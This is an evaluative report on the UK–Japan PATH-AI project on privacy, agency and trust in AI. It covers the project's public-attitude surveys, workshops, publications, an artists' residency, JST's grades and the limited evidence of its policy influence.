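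Despite this optimism, 257 of the 501 respondents agreed that people should not use AI systems unless they are completely safe. Yet 145 of those 257 also agreed that people may use AI if its expected benefits clearly exceed its expected harms. Nakagawa suggests that they were thinking of their own safety in the first question and of society as a whole in the second. They may also have agreed with both statements simply because each sounded reasonable, which would be a reason to treat all the survey's yes-or-no answers with caution.

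A slight majority, 281 people, wanted regulation of both the design and the use of AI, and another 90 wanted regulation of its use alone. This suggests that people in Japan are not entirely at ease with AI.

### Which contrasts survive

Wright and colleagues say that their samples were not random and do not represent either country. The pandemic kept the British researchers out of Japan, and the Japanese side had limited resources, so only the British part relied on interviews throughout. An interviewer can ask what a person means and give doubts time to emerge, while someone filling in a web form is more likely to choose an answer and move on. This difference in method alone could make British people seem more troubled and Japanese people more content.

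Wright and colleagues describe the questions as translated from English, but according to the Japanese note on the joint research, they were also adapted. Adaptation makes a questionnaire easier to understand, but it also makes answers harder to compare between the two countries, especially when a question uses a word like "agency", which has no exact Japanese equivalent.

Wright and colleagues point out that few respondents had direct experience of the technologies, though this is less true of contact tracing apps than of symptom checkers and care robots. Almost half of the Japanese survey respondents had downloaded the contact tracing app COCOA, compared with an estimated 20% of the population. The findings on apps therefore come from people who knew them but were more willing than average to install them.

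The difference over the NHS is least affected by these problems, because it does not depend on percentages and the two health systems explain why people would fear privatisation in the UK but not in Japan. The finding that people in Japan approve of the idea of care robots is also fairly secure, because the small and large samples agree. The evidence does not show how far British opinion differs, or whether the cause is culture, the shortage of care workers or the choice of respondents. The contrasts between duty and doing the right thing, and between weak and powerful technology, are too uncertain to guide policy.

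According to Nakagawa's report for fiscal 2021, Sakura's group, also on the Japanese side, surveyed people about assistants such as Siri and found that some treated them like people while others treated them purely as objects. How people treated the assistants had no consistent link to how often or how long they had used them. From a separate survey of chatbot users in China, the group concluded that the political and social system also has a large effect, which researchers could easily mistake for a cultural one.

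The British team planned to publish a fuller account of its methods and results in early 2022. RIKEN AIP (2023) released the findings in March 2023, but the British half was still the interim report, translated into Japanese.

Two larger surveys have since covered some of the same topics, but each in only one country. In June 2023 Nakagawa presented a survey of 4,868 people in Japan about AI in medicine, justice and policymaking. Its medical part covered diagnostic chatbots, support for diagnosis and surgery, and sorting patients by urgency, but not care robots. It compared 1,079 members of the public with 544 doctors and nurses, so it is better suited to showing differences between these groups than between countries.

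In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports a representative survey on eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from a survey in 2022–23. The repeated questions can be used to track changes in British opinion, but not to compare it with Japan's. These changes matter here because the 2021 fieldwork was done before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and talking to a machine was still unfamiliar to most people at the time. A fair test of the difference over robots would require asking representative samples in both countries the same questions in the same format.

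## Films, publications and evidence of policy influence

The British team promised a fuller report for early 2022, but it may never have appeared. Wright and colleagues called their 2021 publication a short version of an interim report, and RIKEN AIP was still releasing the interim findings in March 2023. Nakagawa's closing report mentions a results report on the Turing's website but gives no title or date, so this could be the same document.

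### The international governance framework

The project's most ambitious promise was an international framework for governing AI, with a conference and publications to follow.

The British team did hold the planned discussions with stakeholders, in the three online workshops about medical chatbots:

- On 15 July 2022, participants discussed who should count as a stakeholder.
- On 15 August, they discussed how to assess a chatbot's impact.
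- On 23 September, they discussed how ready countries were to use such tools.

Each workshop had at most four participants from Japan. The workshops laid useful groundwork but did not produce an agreed framework. Nakagawa describes the outcome as a shared awareness of the problems and a range of opinions, including on what each country should prepare.

Events also departed from the planned order. The two public workshops that served as the conference took place in June 2021 and March 2022, before the discussions with stakeholders, so they could not include the results. The publications meant to follow the conference became general publicity for the project. Narihara's group did propose guidelines for governing AI agents. These guidelines cover the duties of developers and users, international coordination and controls within companies.

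The joint design work became a study of contact tracing apps whose recommendations concern Japan. Nakagawa starts from a simulation by Luca Ferretti and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2020. On Nakagawa's reading, an app could stop an epidemic from growing without other measures if about 60% of people installed it and 70% of those it warned took a test and isolated within a day.

Japan's app, COCOA, fell far short of this. By 24 August 2020 people had downloaded it about 14.6 million times, a number equal to just over a tenth of the population, but only 386 users had registered an infection. The government had designed it to make people more careful rather than to find and isolate those infected, and many people who received a warning could not get a test.

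To prevent false reports, the designers also required infected users to obtain a number from HER-SYS, the government's database of COVID-19 patients, before they could warn others. Nakagawa suspects that the link to HER-SYS caused many of the app's faults, and objects that it connected an anonymous app to sensitive medical records. Accepting some false alarms would have been simpler.

For a future pandemic, Nakagawa suggests that employers and schools ask everyone to install such an app. They would not need to make it compulsory, because peer pressure would persuade most people. This might work, but it fits badly with a project about agency, since people who install an app to avoid their colleagues' disapproval have not chosen it very freely.

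Nakagawa also favours a simpler system in which customers scan a code at a shop or event and receive a message if an infected person was there. Few local governments had adopted it because each had its own data protection rules, but a 2021 reform was expected to remove this obstacle.

### Publications

The closing report lists 24 refereed papers and 28 others but does not identify which acknowledge the grant. The totals therefore count what the researchers published during those years, which is much more than the project produced.

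Some of the papers have little to do with AI, such as one on how Chinese newspapers and magazines assign blame in medical disputes and one on a training course in science communication. Nine of the 52 are by two legal scholars, Emiko Shinyashiki and Kentaro Hirayama, whom the report does not list as project members or collaborators. Several of these concern English employment law. One article by Sakura appears twice under slightly different titles. A separate list of 28 books, chapters and similar items includes a comic-book version of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* that Sakura supervised.

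Other papers develop the project's themes. Nakagawa and Akiko Orita's *Using deceased people's personal data* (2022) discusses what should happen to people's data after they die. Sakura's *Robot and Ukiyo-e* (2021) connects Japanese prints with cultural differences in how people relate to robots. Nakagawa also published a paper on trust in AI agents and avatars in 2022. On the British side, the interim report's abstract lists both countries' funders, so the report counts as a product of the grant even under a strict definition.

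Nakagawa cites two prizes as evidence of the work's social value. One, awarded in May 2020, recognised an article on ethics guidelines and the personal AI agent, and related activities. The project was only four months old, so much of the recognised work probably predates it. The other prize went to a data science textbook for which Nakagawa wrote one section.

None of the 52 papers has an author from the British team. This is disappointing for a joint project, especially as one reason for the funding call was that British and Japanese scholars wrote few papers together.

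### The artists' residency

The British side also used art to reach people who would not read a report. Somerset House Studios, part of a London arts centre, ran a residency with the Creative Computing Institute of the University of the Arts London (UAL). According to Somerset House's *PATH-AI Residency Programme*, three artists worked remotely for six months, starting from the interim report's themes and findings. Somerset House presented the results in 2022.

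Chris Zhongtian Yuan's *Cloudy Song* has the clearest connection to the 2021 fieldwork, which asked people about a helpful care robot. In the film, a future exile tries to recover their memory with the help of what Somerset House calls a "somewhat ineffectual 'care robot'". Yuan shot it in black and white on 16mm in the vaults of Somerset House. The soundtrack combines scrambled AI-generated music with original music by Lu Yan, a musician from Wuhan. The film links music and memory with the Chinese diaspora.

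The other two films received more recognition. Nouf Aljowaysir's *Ana Min Wein* (*Where Am I From?*) won the Lumen Prize for Moving Image in 2023, and Juan Covelli's *Los Caídos* (*The Fallen*) received an honorary mention for New Animation Art at the 2025 Prix Ars Electronica, according to Somerset House's *Privacy, Agency and Trust*. *The New York Times* released Aljowaysir's film in its Op-Docs series in 2024, which probably brought it a much larger audience than any of the project's papers. The awards are good evidence of artistic quality, but not of whether the films changed anyone's views on AI.

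In January 2026 Somerset House Studios (2026) invited applications for a joint residency with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which it said "builds on" the PATH-AI residency. The new residency again supports three artists working remotely, but for three months of research and development. Each artist receives a £7,500 fee and £7,500 for production.

The successor residency has a much closer link to policymakers. The call promised the artists a place at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in June 2026, where they would show work in progress to officials from more than 80 countries. It was open only to artists based outside the UK and particularly sought non-Western perspectives. It also banned generative AI tools in the artworks, which would have excluded part of the soundtrack of *Cloudy Song*. An EU-funded project that helps countries carry out UNESCO's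 recommendation on AI ethics funds the residency, according to Somerset House's *UNESCO AI Ethics Residency*.

This is the clearest case of another organisation taking up something PATH-AI began, although UNESCO and Somerset House adopted the format of the residency, not the project's research findings.

### JST's evaluation

JST's reviewers assessed the Japanese half of the project. They read the closing report, questioned the team on 24 February 2023 and completed their evaluation in May. They gave the following grades:

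| Aspect | Grade |
|---|---|
| Overall | Sufficient results |
| Goals | Sufficiently appropriate |
| Management | Sufficiently well run |
| Results and achievement of goals | A certain level of results |
| Prospects for use | Highly promising |
| Contribution to HITE | Contributed greatly |

The lowest grade was for what the project had achieved. The reviewers wanted the separate strands joined up. They also thought the team had not clearly shown how to realise privacy, agency and trust across cultures, although it had promised this in the project's title.

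They most strongly praised the work on personal AI agents. They thought its analysis of ethical, legal and social questions could have a large effect on policy and business, and that later researchers would use it as a reference point. They also praised the comparison of how people and robots appear in pictures, the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, and the analysis of how law and the design of technology can each govern AI.

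The reviewers also had several reservations:

- The project had not made clear whether Japan differed from Britain in how people accept technology, or how to deal with cultural differences.
- It had not gone far enough on international governance. The reviewers wanted closer work between the two teams, and a clearer division between what happens on global platforms and what national law controls.
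- It mostly described the present, although ChatGPT had shown how fast the field was changing. The reviewers suggested simulations or other ways to capture change.
- It tended to treat AI as one thing, without separating its types, uses or stages of development.
- It had compared the public with experts without fully explaining why their views differed.
- It had not turned its findings into a checklist that developers and users of AI could apply to their own work.

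The first two reservations are the most serious because they concern the purpose of a UK–Japan project. The complaint about ChatGPT is less fair. OpenAI released it only four months before the Japanese team finished, and Kokuryo's December 2023 report on the HITE programme notes that the last call for projects was in 2019, too early to ask for work on generative AI. The checklist would have been a more realistic addition, since the team already had its comparison of guidelines and its survey results.

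The reviewers included Hideaki Shiroyama, Hitoshi Matsubara, Yuko Murakami and Kokuryo, who directed HITE. According to Kokuryo's report, all four had sat on the joint British-Japanese panel that chose PATH-AI for funding. The reviewers were therefore not independent of the project and had some reason to want it to succeed, which makes their criticisms more convincing than their praise.

Kokuryo also reports that the Japanese team received ¥24 million in direct funding, close to the average for the six projects, and that the pandemic severely restricted all six. PATH-AI was the first to have its final evaluation, and the other five were due to have theirs in January 2024.

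### Evidence of policy influence

The nearest example of a policy document that uses and credits the project's findings is a proposal on building trust in a digital society by JST's Center for Research and Development Strategy. According to Nakagawa's closing report, the proposal refers to Ohya's distinction between trust and trustworthiness, and to the idea of matching controls to the gap in knowledge between user and provider.

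Nakagawa and Ohya both spoke at the centre's seminars on trust in August 2021 and continued to work with it, so the ideas probably reached the proposal through them. But the centre belongs to the agency that funded the project, and the proposal is about research strategy and sets no rules that companies must follow.

Ohya also addressed a metaverse study group at the communications ministry in August 2022. According to the closing report, Ohya raised the problem of trust in avatars, which resembles the problem of trust in AI agents, and the ministry used the material in its own presentations. JST's reviewers list the study group among the recipients of the project's results, but they had read the closing report, so this may not be independent confirmation.

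Other members advised public bodies, with no recorded effect on policy. In March 2021 Nakagawa presented work on the legal status of AI agents to the government's council on human-centric AI. The work came directly from the project, but the closing report mentions no resulting decision. Ohya spoke about AI and regulation to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in May 2021, and about surveillance and freedom at the Supreme Court's training institute in July. These talks show that officials and politicians wanted to hear from the researchers, as they had before the project.

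Committee seats are even weaker evidence of policy influence. Nakagawa was deputy chair of a study group at Japan's competition regulator, which published a report on algorithms and competition in March 2021, but competition was not one of the project's main topics. Nakagawa and Ohya also sat on economy ministry committees on "agile governance", in which regulators keep revising rules as technology changes. The closing report says the two used the project's results there, but not which results they used or what difference the results made.

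Nakagawa, Ohya and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, another member of the Japanese team, helped to write Japan's 2019 AI principles before PATH-AI began, so that work cannot be an effect of the project. Leslie's work for the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI should be credited to PATH-AI only if there is a documented link. JST's evaluation mentions no such link and names only Japanese policy bodies.

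The claims about practical use are also uncertain. The closing report suggests that PATH-AI contributed indirectly to personal data management tools that some local governments now use. But Koichi Hashida, a PATH-AI member, led the work on those tools in another HITE project, which began in October 2018, so that project could have influenced PATH-AI instead. Narihara advised the technology company NTT Data on its AI governance, and Sakura's group worked on international standards for robot interfaces. According to the closing report, however, there was still no clear evidence that the group's research on culture had affected companies.

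The project is more likely to have influenced UNESCO than any other international body, because a UNESCO official attended the 2022 workshops. Nakagawa believes that the participants' views reached the organisation, but gives no example of UNESCO acting on them. UNESCO's member states had adopted the recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, eight months before the first workshop, so there is clearer evidence that UNESCO influenced the project.
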